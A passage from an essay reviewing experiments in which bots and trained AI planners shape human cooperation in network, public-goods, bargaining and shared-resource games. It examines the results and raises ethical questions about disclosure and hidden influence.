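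Players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots around them made more random choices, and they preferred bots that made none to the bots that helped most. The survey asked about all of a player's neighbours together, so players may have blamed some people for a bot's odd behaviour.

If manipulation means hidden influence, the objection is that players mistook a bot's programmed error for a person's decision. To test whether the benefit depended on this false belief, Shirado and Christakis ran 20 more sessions with 340 new people, using the same networks and the most successful kind of bot. They told these players which neighbours were bots, but not how the bots would behave. These groups took 153.4 seconds, compared with 103.1 when the bots were hidden. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.435), and the researchers concluded that the benefit remained. They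 later reported that bots that changed people's social ties also worked when identified as bots.

The bots still seem to have helped when players knew about them, since those groups took 153.4 seconds, well below the 232.4 that groups took without bots. But the researchers report no direct test of the disclosed sessions against the sessions without bots. The difference between hidden and disclosed bots was not significant, but with 20 sessions of each, that doesn't show they work equally well. Going by the figures alone, disclosure reduced the time saved by nearly two-fifths. Knowing about the bots also led players to treat them differently. One assumed the bots knew what they were doing, so tried to work mainly with the humans. Another kept changing colour to help the bots resolve their other clashes.

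In Scientific American's *Pushy AI Bots Nudge Humans to Change Behavior*, Christakis explained the result by saying that people don't mind a bot that is "helping me do my job". Iain Couzin, who studies collective behaviour and had no part in the research, welcomed the work but warned about "the potential for manipulation". His warning seems fair, because someone could use the same few lines of code to pursue a goal that players did not share.

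### When noise doesn't help

In the colour game, players lost no money just by breaking up a comfortable arrangement with their neighbours, because only the whole group's success earned a bonus. Gächter (2017) points out in *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* that people in large organisations often have local incentives too. He compares them to two hunters who can catch a stag only together. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who settles for a rabbit is sure to eat. Likewise, a department that has met its own targets may refuse to disrupt its work for the sake of the whole company, however many bots are making errors around it.

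Noise can also make it harder for a group to agree. Jones and Christakis (2024), in *Bringing Leaders of Network Sub-Groups Closer Together Does Not Facilitate Consensus*, asked 216 groups of 16 people to settle unanimously on red or blue. Half of each group earned more if red won and half if blue won, but nobody earned a bonus if the group failed to agree within five minutes. The researchers added noise by sometimes showing players the wrong colour for a neighbour. Without noise, 24 of 72 groups agreed. That fell to 18 of 72 when each affected link had a 5 per cent chance of showing the wrong colour, and to 9 of 72 at 10 per cent.

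This experiment doesn't directly test noisy bots, because false information about a neighbour isn't the same as a neighbour who really makes an odd choice. But it suggests that noise helps only if people are too rigid to begin with. These players were already flexible, choosing the colour they didn't want more than 10 per cent of the time even when just one neighbour showed it.

When a group is deadlocked because people see too little of their network, a mediator might free them, without misleading anyone, by showing them more of it. This may be a more honest remedy than adding noise. In *Counting Strict Gridlock on Graphs*, Jones and Winkeler (2026) analyse groups that are trying to agree on one colour, where everyone adopts the most common colour among their neighbours. Such a group can get stuck with different colours in different parts of the network. They prove that this can't happen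 if everyone is linked to everyone else, though real people don't follow the rule so strictly.

### Generous bots and dishonest people

Bots can also affect how honest people are with one another. In an experiment published in 2026, researchers in Toulouse had groups of five people search a table of 225 hidden numbers for the highest values. In each of 20 rounds, each player opened three cells and could rate each one with up to five stars. The stars changed the cells' colours on everyone's screen, so honest ratings led the others to good cells. But the researchers paid players by rank, with €20 for first place, €15 for second and €10 for the rest, which gave them a reason to mislead one another.

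Seventy people played with one another. Another 115 each played with four bots while believing their partners were the other people in the room. The software made everyone wait for the others after each round to keep up the illusion. The researchers told people the truth afterwards and offered to delete their data, but nobody accepted.

People found better cells when the bots rated honestly. They averaged 0.56 with four honest bots and 0.31 with four misleading ones, where 1 is the best possible score. But people gave misleading ratings more often when there were more honest bots. They seem to have used the bots' good information while hiding what they knew. The share of people who rated honestly was highest when the bots gave stars only to cells worth more than 50.

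These results are evidence against the idea that people will simply copy a well-behaved bot, although each bot condition had only 10 to 20 participants. The comparison with all-human groups is even weaker evidence, because those groups played eight months later in a different laboratory.

### Simulated people and real ones

Some claims about cooperative bots come from computer models with no human subjects. *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) simulates players in a public goods game over 10,000 generations, with strategies that earn more tending to spread. Adding bots that always contribute doesn't make the simulated players more generous, because free riding is just as profitable among generous neighbours. Adding bots that copy the player does make them more generous, because it changes how much a player gains by contributing.

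In the four-person game from the first section, a player loses 0.6 by contributing a token. If two of the other three players are bots that copy her, her token brings in two more, each worth 0.4 to her, and she gains 0.2 overall. In general, Hintze and Adami find that contributing pays when

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1),

where *r* is the number by which the game multiplies contributions, *k* is the number of other players and *ρ* is the share of them who copy. In the four-person game *r* is 1.6 and *k* is 3, so the break-even point comes when half the others copy.

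The arithmetic is sound, but the model assumes that bots copy perfectly and that players respond only to earnings. Somebody would also have to pay for the bots' contributions. One advantage of copying is that an operator could announce it, like the open refund for the village well, so the mediation could be honest. Hintze and Adami acknowledge concerns about manipulation and consent, but suggest that people may accept such bots easily because cooperation is "in the interest of all". Cooperation in a price-fixing cartel, however, harms customers.

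*Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which bots were placed among players on a grid. The bots raised or lowered the earnings of everyone near them, whether or not those players cooperated. When the temptation to defect was weak, bots that imposed the largest penalty could sustain high cooperation even at a tenth of the population. But as the number of bots grew, players' average earnings fell even though cooperation stayed high, partly because bots took places that partners would otherwise have filled.

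Real people may respond much less than simulated ones. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played ten rounds of a public goods game with bots that always contributed, contributed conditionally or free-rode. Average contributions began at roughly 40 to 50 tokens and declined to around 30 to 40, and they differed only slightly with the bots' strategy. Groups with the conditional bots, the nearest equivalent to Hintze and Adami's copying bots, tended to give slightly less than groups with the free riders.

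## Can an algorithm raise cooperation by changing who meets whom and who gets what?

In a network game that Shirado and Christakis ran in 2018 and reported in 2020, bots raised cooperation only when they gave people the chance to leave neighbours who defected. Each of 16 people had a bot as a neighbour. When the bots cooperated in every round, cooperation declined much as it did in groups without bots. Bots that copied their human neighbour's last choice, a strategy known as tit-for-tat, did no better.

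### Cutting ties

The experiment involved 1,024 people in 64 groups, with eight groups for each version of the game. In every version, the software picked about 5 per cent of all pairs of people after each round. One member of each pair could then end the link between them or, if there was none, create one, without the other's consent. Before deciding, that person could see whether the other had just cooperated.

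In three versions, the bots made extra offers of this kind to their human neighbours, so that about 16 per cent of pairs could change in each round. Across versions, the bots differed only in the changes they offered.

| What the bots offered | Cooperating in first round | Cooperating in last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A random change | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
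| An end to a link with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Random offers were enough to stop the decline. Groups that received them finished 32 percentage points above groups without bots, and groups with the tie-cutting bots finished another 11 points higher. The bots that made introductions offered just as many changes, but their groups finished lowest of the four. Giving people more chances to change partners seems to help only if they can use some of those chances to leave a partner.

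The 19-point rise probably overstates the effect of the tie-cutting bots, because their groups happened to start below the first-round average of 68.2 per cent across the six main versions. Measured from that average, cooperation rose by about 11 points. Shirado and Christakis also report that the trend under tie-cutting bots differed from every other trend (p < 0.001). However, their statistical model lets groups differ in their average level of cooperation but not in how fast it changes, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence from eight groups.

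Cutting ties works by lowering what defectors can expect to earn. A cooperator with six cooperating neighbours earns $0.30 a round, as much as a defector with three. Defecting still pays more in any single round, but defectors lose neighbours in later rounds. With the tie-cutting bots, cooperators gradually came to earn more than defectors, which did not happen in any of the other five main versions.

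Introductions had the opposite effect. A defector who met another cooperator gained $0.10 a round and had no new reason to change. The cooperator paid $0.05 a round for a link she couldn't refuse. Introductions between two cooperators also caused problems, because a player who cooperates pays for every neighbour. Shirado and Christakis found that people became less willing to cooperate as their number of neighbours grew, and more willing as the number and share of cooperators among them grew.

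The bots' generosity doesn't explain the result. Each bot gave its neighbour $0.10 a round, or $3 over the game, but the bots that only cooperated gave the same amount and cooperation still declined. Having fewer links could also have raised the cooperation rate while lowering what people earned, but players built new links after losing some in the early rounds, and by the end had about as many as players in groups without bots.

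Shirado and Christakis describe cutting ties as "decentralized ostracism", because players decide for themselves whom to exclude. Ostracism can be unfair when the only evidence is a person's last choice, because someone who stopped cooperating after her neighbours exploited her looks the same as a determined free rider. Shirado and Christakis also warn that bots that draw people into tight clusters could encourage group-think and echo chambers.

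### One bot with three moves

Sixteen bots for 16 people is a large intervention, so Shirado and Christakis next tried a single bot with five links, about as many as an average player. It followed a rule based on the earlier results:

1. If the bot's neighbour has just defected, the bot drops that neighbour and links to someone who has just cooperated.
2. If the neighbour has cooperated but has a neighbour who defected, the bot offers the chance to cut that link.
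3. If the neighbour and all of her neighbours have cooperated, the bot offers to introduce her to another cooperator.

Cooperation rose in these groups too. In later rounds, more than half of the bot's interventions were introductions. These had failed badly when bots relied on them from the start, but now the bot was introducing people already surrounded by cooperators. It also moved to the edge of the network as people began to sustain cooperation without it.

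Shirado and Christakis credit the bot's ability to adapt for the rise in cooperation. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version with a single bot that only cut ties, so adapting may have added little.

As in the colour game, players in most groups didn't know about the bots. They could ignore any offer, but they couldn't stop someone else from dropping them. The researchers chose the goal of more cooperation, and players had no say in it. In eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis told players which neighbours were bots and which offers the bots had made. The tie-cutting bots still worked. As the researchers describe it, they didn't tell players the rule behind the offers, so players would have had to work out for themselves that the bots were singling out defectors.

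### A planner that keeps defectors connected

The planner that McKee and colleagues trained reached a similar level of cooperation without driving defectors out. Training by trial and error takes far more rounds than people could play, so the researchers first built simulated players. They used games that people had played without the trained planner to estimate how a player's choices depend on her surroundings. After the first round, a simulated player cooperated with probability

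1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *z* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*n* + *β*₃*r* + *θ*.

Here *s* is the player's number of neighbours, *n* is the number of them who cooperate, *r* is the share who do, and *θ* is her inclination to cooperate, which varies from player to player. The *β*s are the same for everyone. A higher *z* means a greater chance of cooperating, and a *z* of 0 means an even chance. A second set of estimates determined how often simulated players accepted a recommendation, depending on whether it was to make or break a link and whether the other player had just cooperated.

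The planner began by making random recommendations and improved over as many as 50 million simulated rounds. McKee and colleagues describe their aim as maximising cooperation, but they rewarded the planner for a combination of the players' money and a measure of the quality of its recommendations. The reward therefore gave some weight to making players better off, not only to making them cooperate. The researchers trained 30 copies from different random starting points, found that they learned similar strategies, and picked one to test with people.

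They tested it with 768 people in 48 groups of 16, comparing it with three other planners. One never changed the network, and another recommended changes at random. The third followed Shirado and Christakis in clustering cooperators, recommending first that they separate from defectors and then that they link to one another. On average, 69.5 per cent of players cooperated in the first round.

| Planner | Groups | Cooperating in round 15 |
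|---|---|---|
| No changes | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Clustering of cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner nearly always recommended links between two cooperators and advised ending links between two defectors. Its advice on links between a cooperator and a defector changed during the game. The average defector received 1.4 recommendations per round to connect with cooperators in the first four rounds and 0.9 in the last four, and the planner increasingly advised breaking such links.

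This produced a dense core of players, 96.7 per cent of them cooperators, with most defectors around the edge. A typical defector had only a few neighbours, almost all cooperators, while a typical cooperator had many neighbours of both kinds.

A neural network's strategy is hard to read from its millions of calculations, so McKee and colleagues wrote a simple imitation of it. Their "encouragement" planner bases the probability of each recommendation only on the round number and what the two players in a pair last chose. It recommends breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 per cent of the time in round 1 and 72.2 per cent of the time in the last round.

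In 14 new groups, cooperation rose about as fast under the simple planner as under the trained one, with no significant difference between them. The simple planner also clearly outperformed the three comparison planners. This doesn't prove that the simple and trained planners are equally good, but it leaves little reason to use the neural network. Training it was still useful, because the researchers might never have thought of the simple rule otherwise.

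### Why conciliation worked the second time

Introducing defectors to cooperators failed badly in the 2020 study, but the 2023 planner also did it often. The results probably differed because of what else the planner did.

The bots that made introductions in the 2020 study only added links. A defector could gain cooperating neighbours without losing any others, and each new link made cooperating more expensive for both people it connected. The trained planner linked defectors to cooperators and removed their links to other defectors, so they ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Cooperating costs $0.15 a round with three neighbours and $0.40 with eight. Data from the 2020 study suggest that people are most willing to cooperate in small neighbourhoods full of cooperators.

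Timing probably mattered too. If a defector starts cooperating, a cooperator linked to him gains as much from the link each round as she used to lose, so she breaks even once he has cooperated for as many rounds as he defected. She has plenty of time to recover her losses if the link was made in round 1, but almost none if it was made in round 14. This may be why the planner became less forgiving, though nobody has confirmed it.

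McKee and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that people cooperated because the planner's unusually dense networks gave them more neighbours. Cooperation fell under a planner that matched this density but ignored what players chose, and it collapsed under another that made as many links as it could.

This evidence doesn't establish that conciliation works better than ostracism. Groups with the tie-cutting bots in the 2020 study finished at 79.4 per cent cooperation after 30 rounds, slightly higher than the trained planner's 77.7 per cent after 15. Clustering did much worse than the trained planner in the 2023 experiment, but the researchers wrote the clustering rule by hand, whereas training had refined the planner's strategy over millions of rounds. A better-tuned form of ostracism might close some of the gap. But the training could have produced a strategy of ostracism, and it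 produced one of conciliation instead.

Conciliation is also kinder to people who defect for understandable reasons because it gives them time to change their minds, but someone has to bear the losses from their defection in the meantime.

### Were the cooperators helped or used?

Under the trained planner, defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had assumed that cooperation spreads when it pays better than defection. They suggest that people may have cooperated anyway because they wanted to be fair or to do what others did. If so, the planner relied on people acting on these motives even though they could have earned more by defecting.

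Cooperators still seem to have done better with the planner than they would have in a fixed network. If 43 per cent of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, she receives about $0.043 per link and pays $0.05, a small loss. If 78 per cent cooperate, she gains almost $0.03 per link, and cooperators also had more links under the planner. These figures are rough because a player's neighbours aren't a perfectly representative sample of the group. But McKee and colleagues found that groups with the planner had high earnings and low inequality compared with the other groups.

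The individual recommendations are harder to defend. A cooperator who follows the planner's advice to link to a defector will lose money in the next round unless the defector starts cooperating. The link may benefit the group, but the cooperator bears the risk. Some defectors never start cooperating, and the cooperators linked to them get nothing back.

Players could reject any recommendation, which makes this planner far less troubling than one that imposes links. McKee and colleagues present this choice as respecting people's autonomy. But a right to refuse is less useful to someone who doesn't know why she has received a recommendation. The researchers don't report telling players what the planner was designed to achieve, and they mention explaining its policy only as future work. A player could reasonably have assumed that the recommendations were meant to benefit her, in which case the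 planner's influence was partly hidden even though she saw and approved every change.

I think the planner helped cooperators as a group but used some of them as individuals without asking them. This would be easy to fix with the simple version, because an operator could explain it to players in two sentences. It connects people who haven't contributed with people who have, to encourage the non-contributors to start, and it recommends separation more readily as the game goes on. Some cooperators would probably be willing to be connected with non-contributors for this purpose. But some players might defect early because they know the planner will be lenient.

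### Dividing a shared pool

Ostracism and conciliation can get people to give only if they have something to give. In a shared fishery or a loan fund, people who give nothing may have nothing left. Koster and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which an unlucky or selfish choice can leave a player in that position.

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, a planner divides some or all of the pool among them. Each player keeps part of her share as earnings and returns the rest. The returned units grow by 40 per cent before going back into the pool, which can hold at most 200 units. The game ends if the pool runs out.

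If the planner hands out the whole pool, players need to return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71 per cent, to refill the pool. With a full pool and equal shares, each player receives 50, can keep about 14 and returns about 36. They could repeat this indefinitely, but any player would gain more in a given round by keeping all 50.

The researchers first tried simple planners that mix two principles of fairness. If *R* is the size of the pool and *cᵢ* is what player *i* returned in the last round, her next share is

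*w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × *cᵢ* / (the sum of all four returns).

When *w* is 1, the planner divides the pool equally, and when *w* is 0, it divides the pool in proportion to what each player returned. Suppose one player keeps all 50 units and the other three return about 36 each, so the pool falls to 150. In the next round, an equal split gives everyone 37.5, while a proportional split gives the free rider nothing and the others 50 each. With *w* at 0.5, the free rider gets 18.75 and the others get 43.75 each.

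Equal shares reward free riding, and the pool usually ran out quickly. Proportional shares punish free riding permanently, because a player who receives nothing has nothing to return and so receives nothing again. Of 40 groups with the proportional planner, 60 per cent kept the pool going for all 40 rounds, but none did so with all four players still taking part, and often only one player was left.

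To train a better planner, Koster and colleagues recorded 537 games and built neural networks that imitated how people had played. They then trained the planner on these simulated players, with the players' total earnings as its reward, and tested it with another 40 groups. Groups with the new planner earned about 150 per cent more than those with the proportional planner, the simple planner whose groups earned the most. Their earnings were also more equal. Their Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and rises with inequality, was just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 for proportional sharing.

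The planner was less successful at keeping everyone in the game. About 65 per cent of its groups sustained the pool to the end, and a little over a third of all its groups did so with all four players still in the game, compared with 30 per cent for the planner that gave equal weight to the two principles.

When the pool was low, the planner favoured people who had returned a lot, and when it was nearly full, the planner shared more equally. It often cut off free riders, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Like the 2023 planner, it gave people a chance to cooperate again, but these players couldn't reject a decision to give them nothing.

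### A rule that players could understand

As with the network planner, the researchers wrote a simple rule to imitate the trained one. They kept the formula above but let *w* depend on the size of the pool:

*w* = (*R*/200)²².

Because the exponent is large, the rule is almost purely proportional until the pool is nearly full. The table shows what the rule would give a player who returned nothing in the last round.

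| Units in the pool | *w* | Share for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Free riders therefore have to wait until the others have rebuilt the pool, and then receive enough to take part properly. In simulations, rules that let them back in sooner did worse because the shares were too small to be useful.

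In a second experiment, groups with the simple rule earned about as much as groups with the trained planner, and their earnings were more equal. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on the larger dataset they had collected and compared it with the simple rule, using 80 groups for each. The new planner's groups earned more, but less equally. Its reward counted only total earnings, so it was not trained to preserve equality when the two conflicted.

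Players clearly preferred the simple rule to the trained planner. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and they were keener to play with it again. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace opaque planners with rules that people can inspect, but the two groups received different explanations. Players with the simple rule learned how it would respond to a full or an empty pool, while those with the trained planner learned only that its goal was for them all to make "the maximum amount of money possible". Koster and colleagues deliberately made the message about the planner less informative. The experiment therefore can't show whether players preferred the rule, the explanation, or both.

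Even the better explanation was rather vague. It told players that the manager (the game's name for the planner) would tend to give to everyone when there was "a lot" in the pool. A player could easily take that to include a pool of 150, where a free rider gets almost nothing. Players would need something more like the table above to make an informed choice about how much to return.

Still, these later experiments gave players more information than most others in this field. Players knew the planner's method in one condition and its aim in the other. An operator could easily tell people both.

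The new planner's benefits also seem to last longer than those of a simple nudge. Koster and colleagues had 80 groups play three games in a row, half with the planner and half with proportional sharing. The groups with proportional sharing also received an explanation of how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. Earnings rose from the first game to the third with the planner and fell without it. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tried to protect a shared resource by setting a default for how much people took from it. A low default reduced what people took only for a while, and its effect faded faster than that of a high one. The comparison is loose because the games differed, but an allocation rule changes the rewards for taking too much, which a default does not.

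Larger communities may need more complicated rules. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulates players who belong to several overlapping pools, with some players much better connected than others. Equal sharing drove cooperation to almost nothing, and proportional sharing held it at about half but with severe inequality. A trained planner raised it to nearly 100 per cent. The paper then extracts a simpler rule that protects poorly connected players from running out, rewards contributions from those in the middle, and stops the best-connected from accumulating too much. No people took part, so this is a promising design for an experiment but not yet evidence about human groups.

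### Letting players choose the planner

Koster and colleagues chose total earnings as the goal on the players' behalf. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had earlier trained a planner to win votes instead, in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022).

In each round of this public goods game, one player received 10 coins. The other three all received the same amount, which was 10 in some groups and less in others. The planner decided how to divide the proceeds of their contributions. People played ten rounds with the planner and ten with a rival, then voted on which to use for a final set of rounds. Each one's chance of being used equaled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

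The planner won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal sharing and 60.8 per cent against a rule that paid people in proportion to what they put in. Its lead was smaller against a rule that paid people according to the share of their own coins they contributed. It won 54.5 per cent of those votes overall and had no clear advantage when starting points were most unequal. Its own policy was similar to that last rule, but it gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. A player who gave two coins therefore did well if she had only two, but not if she had ten.

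Human planners were no better at winning votes. The researchers trained 61 former players as planners for about an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. When 244 new players compared them with the AI, 62.4 per cent voted for the AI. The voters didn't know which planner was human, and Koster and colleagues accept that some might have preferred a person if they had known.

Voting gives players a say over the goal, which they lacked in the other experiments. It could also have led to different choices in the 2025 game, where players preferred the simple rule even though the trained planner eventually earned them more money. A planner rewarded for total earnings can't take that preference into account.

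But a vote protects the majority better than it protects a minority. With three poorer players and one rich one, a planner could seek votes by taking from the rich player. The researchers trained another planner on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it did roughly that when players started with unequal amounts. The rich player soon stopped contributing, everyone was worse off, and most people voted for the original planner. The rich player was protected because the others needed her money. A minority with nothing to withhold would not be, so the researchers suggest building safeguards into the planner's goal, much as laws protect minorities.

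*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this work, argues that transparency gives social policies legitimacy and warns that using opaque algorithms to shape people's relationships could have side effects such as polarisation. It also describes a later method that relies even more on votes. The method starts with a random planner, has people vote between two versions of it, trains a new one on the results and repeats. After about seven cycles, the planner was more popular than strong human-designed rivals.

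Tacchetti and colleagues acknowledge that players who know their choices will train the next planner may try to bias it in their favour, and that voting on a finished policy leaves out the deliberation and representation that democracies rely on. The researchers also decide who votes. In the 2022 experiment, the voters were people in Britain and the United States who had signed up for paid online tasks, so their votes can't show that a village or a workplace would accept the same planner.

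## Does the help still work when people know it comes from a machine?

The noisy bots in the colour game and the tie-cutting bots in the network game still seemed to help after the researchers identified them to players as bots. That makes them easier to defend than a mediator that works only if people think it is human.

But identifying the AI may not be enough. Suppose the operator of the village chat admits that Sam, the invented neighbour, is a program. The households no longer mistake Sam for a person, but they still don't know that a drilling company is paying for the messages.

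### A bot that did better as a human

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people in the United States and Canada play at least 50 rounds of this game. Some played with another person, and others played with S++, a program that learns as it plays, rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes a partner who keeps defecting. The researchers correctly told about half the players whether their partner was a human or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

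Overall, people cooperated 46 per cent of the time with bots and 41 per cent of the time with humans. Cooperation between humans declined during the game, whereas cooperation with bots stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they believed their partner was a bot. Bots that passed as human therefore got more cooperation than real humans did, while bots that people knew about got less and caught up only late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen a long way.

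The bot's learning may have made the effect of disclosure worse. S++ starts with a target payoff equal to what each player gets when both cooperate. If it earns less, it lowers the target and becomes less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People defected more against bots they knew about, so those bots lowered their targets further. Disclosure might have done less harm with a program that kept trying for mutual cooperation.

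The researchers also tried to remedy this honestly, by telling another 190 people that their partner was a bot but that people seemed to do better if they treated it like a human. These players behaved much like those who knew about the bot but got no such advice.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues call the reluctance to cooperate with bots a prejudice, but it may be reasonable. Cooperating means giving something up for a partner, and a program has no use for money. If a player is generous only because she thinks another person will benefit, telling her that her partner is a bot corrects her mistake. A bot that hides what it is gets extra cooperation from her because of that mistake, and the hidden-influence account of manipulation objects to this.

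The researchers think that the people affected should decide whether bots may hide what they are. A bot can't ask permission at the time, because asking would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. They compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen. The comparison is imperfect because a jury knows it can't see the musician, while someone playing with a hidden bot may not know that anything is hidden. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt hoped instead for a right to know in most situations. A general permission to hide would also suit operators who want to persuade people covertly online.

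A closer equivalent to the screen would be to tell everyone that their partner may be a person or a program, without saying which. Fabian Dvorak and colleagues tested something similar. An early version of their study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), describes "transparent" conditions in which people made one decision for a human partner and another for an AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports that, in the published results, trust, fairness, cooperation and coordination fell when people knew that AI had made their partner's decision, but not when they were unsure. A notice that a bot might be present could therefore keep much of the benefit without creating a false belief.

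### When others might be consulting AI

Atella-Suri and Kube's own experiment, at the University of Bonn, is less encouraging. It used the four-person public goods game from the first section, in which each player has 20 tokens, but people played only once. In one condition, 81 people knew that nobody in their group was allowed to consult AI. In another, 80 people couldn't use AI themselves but knew that some of the others in their group might. People in the second condition contributed 7.39 tokens on average, about 22 per cent less than the 9.53 contributed in the first.

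The same people then played a "weakest-link" game, a coordination game in which each player chooses how many of 20 hours to put into a joint project. Each player earns

20 − *her own hours* + 1.6 × (the fewest hours that anyone in the group puts in).

If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32. If one puts in only 5, she earns 23 and the other three earn 8 each. When AI use was possible, effort fell from 12.62 hours to 10.4. The researchers had predicted a rise, because they expected AI advice to help people see that everyone gains from working hard.

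People also felt less close to group members who might use AI, rating their closeness at an average of 5 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.2 for members who couldn't. In the public goods game, they thought others would consider a contribution of 6.61 tokens appropriate when members might use AI, compared with 8.64 when they couldn't.

They had good reason to be unsure what AI would advise. When the researchers presented the public goods game to ChatGPT 5.3 Instant 100 times, it recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and all 20 tokens 54 times.

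The evidence for lower contributions is fairly weak. Atella-Suri and Kube report p = 0.042 and say they used one-sided tests for predictions of this kind, but a standard two-sided test on the reported averages gives a p-value of about 0.07. Some people may also have given less because the rules seemed unfair. Those who thought others might use AI had also learned that a ban applied to them but perhaps not to everyone, and they might have reacted the same way if others had been allowed a calculator.

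Still, the experiment shows that researchers can study beliefs about AI without lying. A third condition let people use AI, so it was true that some group members might be using it.

### A label that made no difference

*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, the experiment in which a bot's generosity barely affected what people gave, also tested whether the bot's label mattered. The 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot, which was described as an AI in some groups and as a human in others. Over ten rounds, people who were told the fourth player was an AI gave only 0.4 tokens out of 100 less than people who were told it was a human.

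The researchers tested whether the true difference could be as large as 5 tokens in either direction, and rejected that possibility. The fall in the Bonn experiment would be almost 11 tokens on this scale, so the two results seem to conflict. The amounts that a person and the rest of her group had given in the previous round did predict her contribution.

The August 2026 revision of the paper limits the conclusion to settings like this one, where the bot was only one of four group members and players saw only the group's total. Because players couldn't tell how much the bot had given, the result doesn't show that people judge an AI by its behaviour instead of its label.

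The equivalence test is also less strict than it sounds. Five tokens is about an eighth of what people typically gave, and the researchers hadn't planned the test in advance. Their analysis seems to treat participants as independent, although people in the same group were responding to one another, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Some participants (18.6 per cent) doubted what the researchers told them about their group. Without them, the gap between the labels was about 3 tokens, still not statistically significant.

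The human majority may also have mattered. The paper contrasts its result with work by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines. Letting people punish one another narrowed that gap, but only punishments and rewards together closed it.

### Worse terms for players who seem to be AI

Whether people are labeled as human or AI can matter a great deal when a group decides how to divide something. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied 2,234 people from 776 groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost cash value as time passed. Any two players could agree on a division, even one that left the third with nothing. Each player's screen labeled the other two as human or AI, but all the players were human, and none of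 them knew how the others' screens labeled her.

In groups with both labels, "AI" players earned £0.725 a round, about 18 per cent less than the £0.879 that "human" players earned. The gap began with the opening offers, when "human" players facing one opponent of each kind offered the "human" 3.3 points on average and the "AI" 2.4. "AI" players were also slightly less likely to be part of the final agreement, joining it in 83.5 per cent of rounds compared with 88.2 per cent for "human" players. But exclusion accounted for less than a third of the earnings gap, and the rest came from "AI" players receiving less when they were included.

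"AI" players earned less even when all three players accepted the deal. These rounds would look like complete successes if only agreement were measured, so evaluators of an AI mediator need to check the terms of a deal as well as whether everyone accepted it.

The experiment also suggests that machines having no use for money isn't the main reason people hold back. The gap was almost as large when the instructions said that an AI player might be acting for a person (£0.148 a round instead of £0.160), although Godazgar and colleagues couldn't quite rule out a modest effect. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate and says so may therefore get a worse deal. The participants all came from one online panel in the United States, and real AI systems may bargain differently from people.

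### One conversation can be enough

People sometimes cooperate very readily with a partner they know to be a machine. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with the language model GPT-5.2. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, and if both defected, each earned 17. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other nothing. After every round there was an 80 per cent chance of another.

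In this version, even a selfish player can earn more points by cooperating than by defecting. Suppose her partner will cooperate until she defects, then never cooperate again. If she always cooperates, she can expect 30/0.2 = 150 points. If she defects from the start, she can expect 37 + 0.8 × 17/0.2 = 105. Her main problem is knowing whether her partner will cooperate, and a conversation can help with that.

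People cooperated with the AI in 49 per cent of rounds without any chat, 84 per cent when they could chat once before each game, and 85 per cent when they chatted before every round. A fourth group chatted with a human partner before every round and cooperated about 8 percentage points less than people did with the AI.

The result shows that a machine can be open about being a machine and still get a lot of cooperation. It doesn't show that conversation removes a bias against machines, because no group played with a human without chatting. The AI was also an unusually good partner, cooperating on the first move in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defecting first. People may have trusted machines somewhat less in general but still cooperated with this one because it behaved so well.

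People also seemed to use different strategies with the two kinds of partner. The most common strategy with humans was tit-for-tat, while with the AI it was cooperating regardless of what the partner did. Cooperation broke down in so few games that Anwar and Georgalos can't reliably tell these strategies apart. If people do stop checking whether a friendly AI is cooperating, an operator with bad intentions could take advantage of them.

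### Why the results disagree

The number of players explains less than it seems to, because the label mattered to the three-member bargaining groups as it did to pairs in the 2019 experiment. In both settings, people could treat the supposed AI worse without hurting anyone else. But in a public goods game, a player who wants to give the AI less has to give less to the two other people in her group as well.

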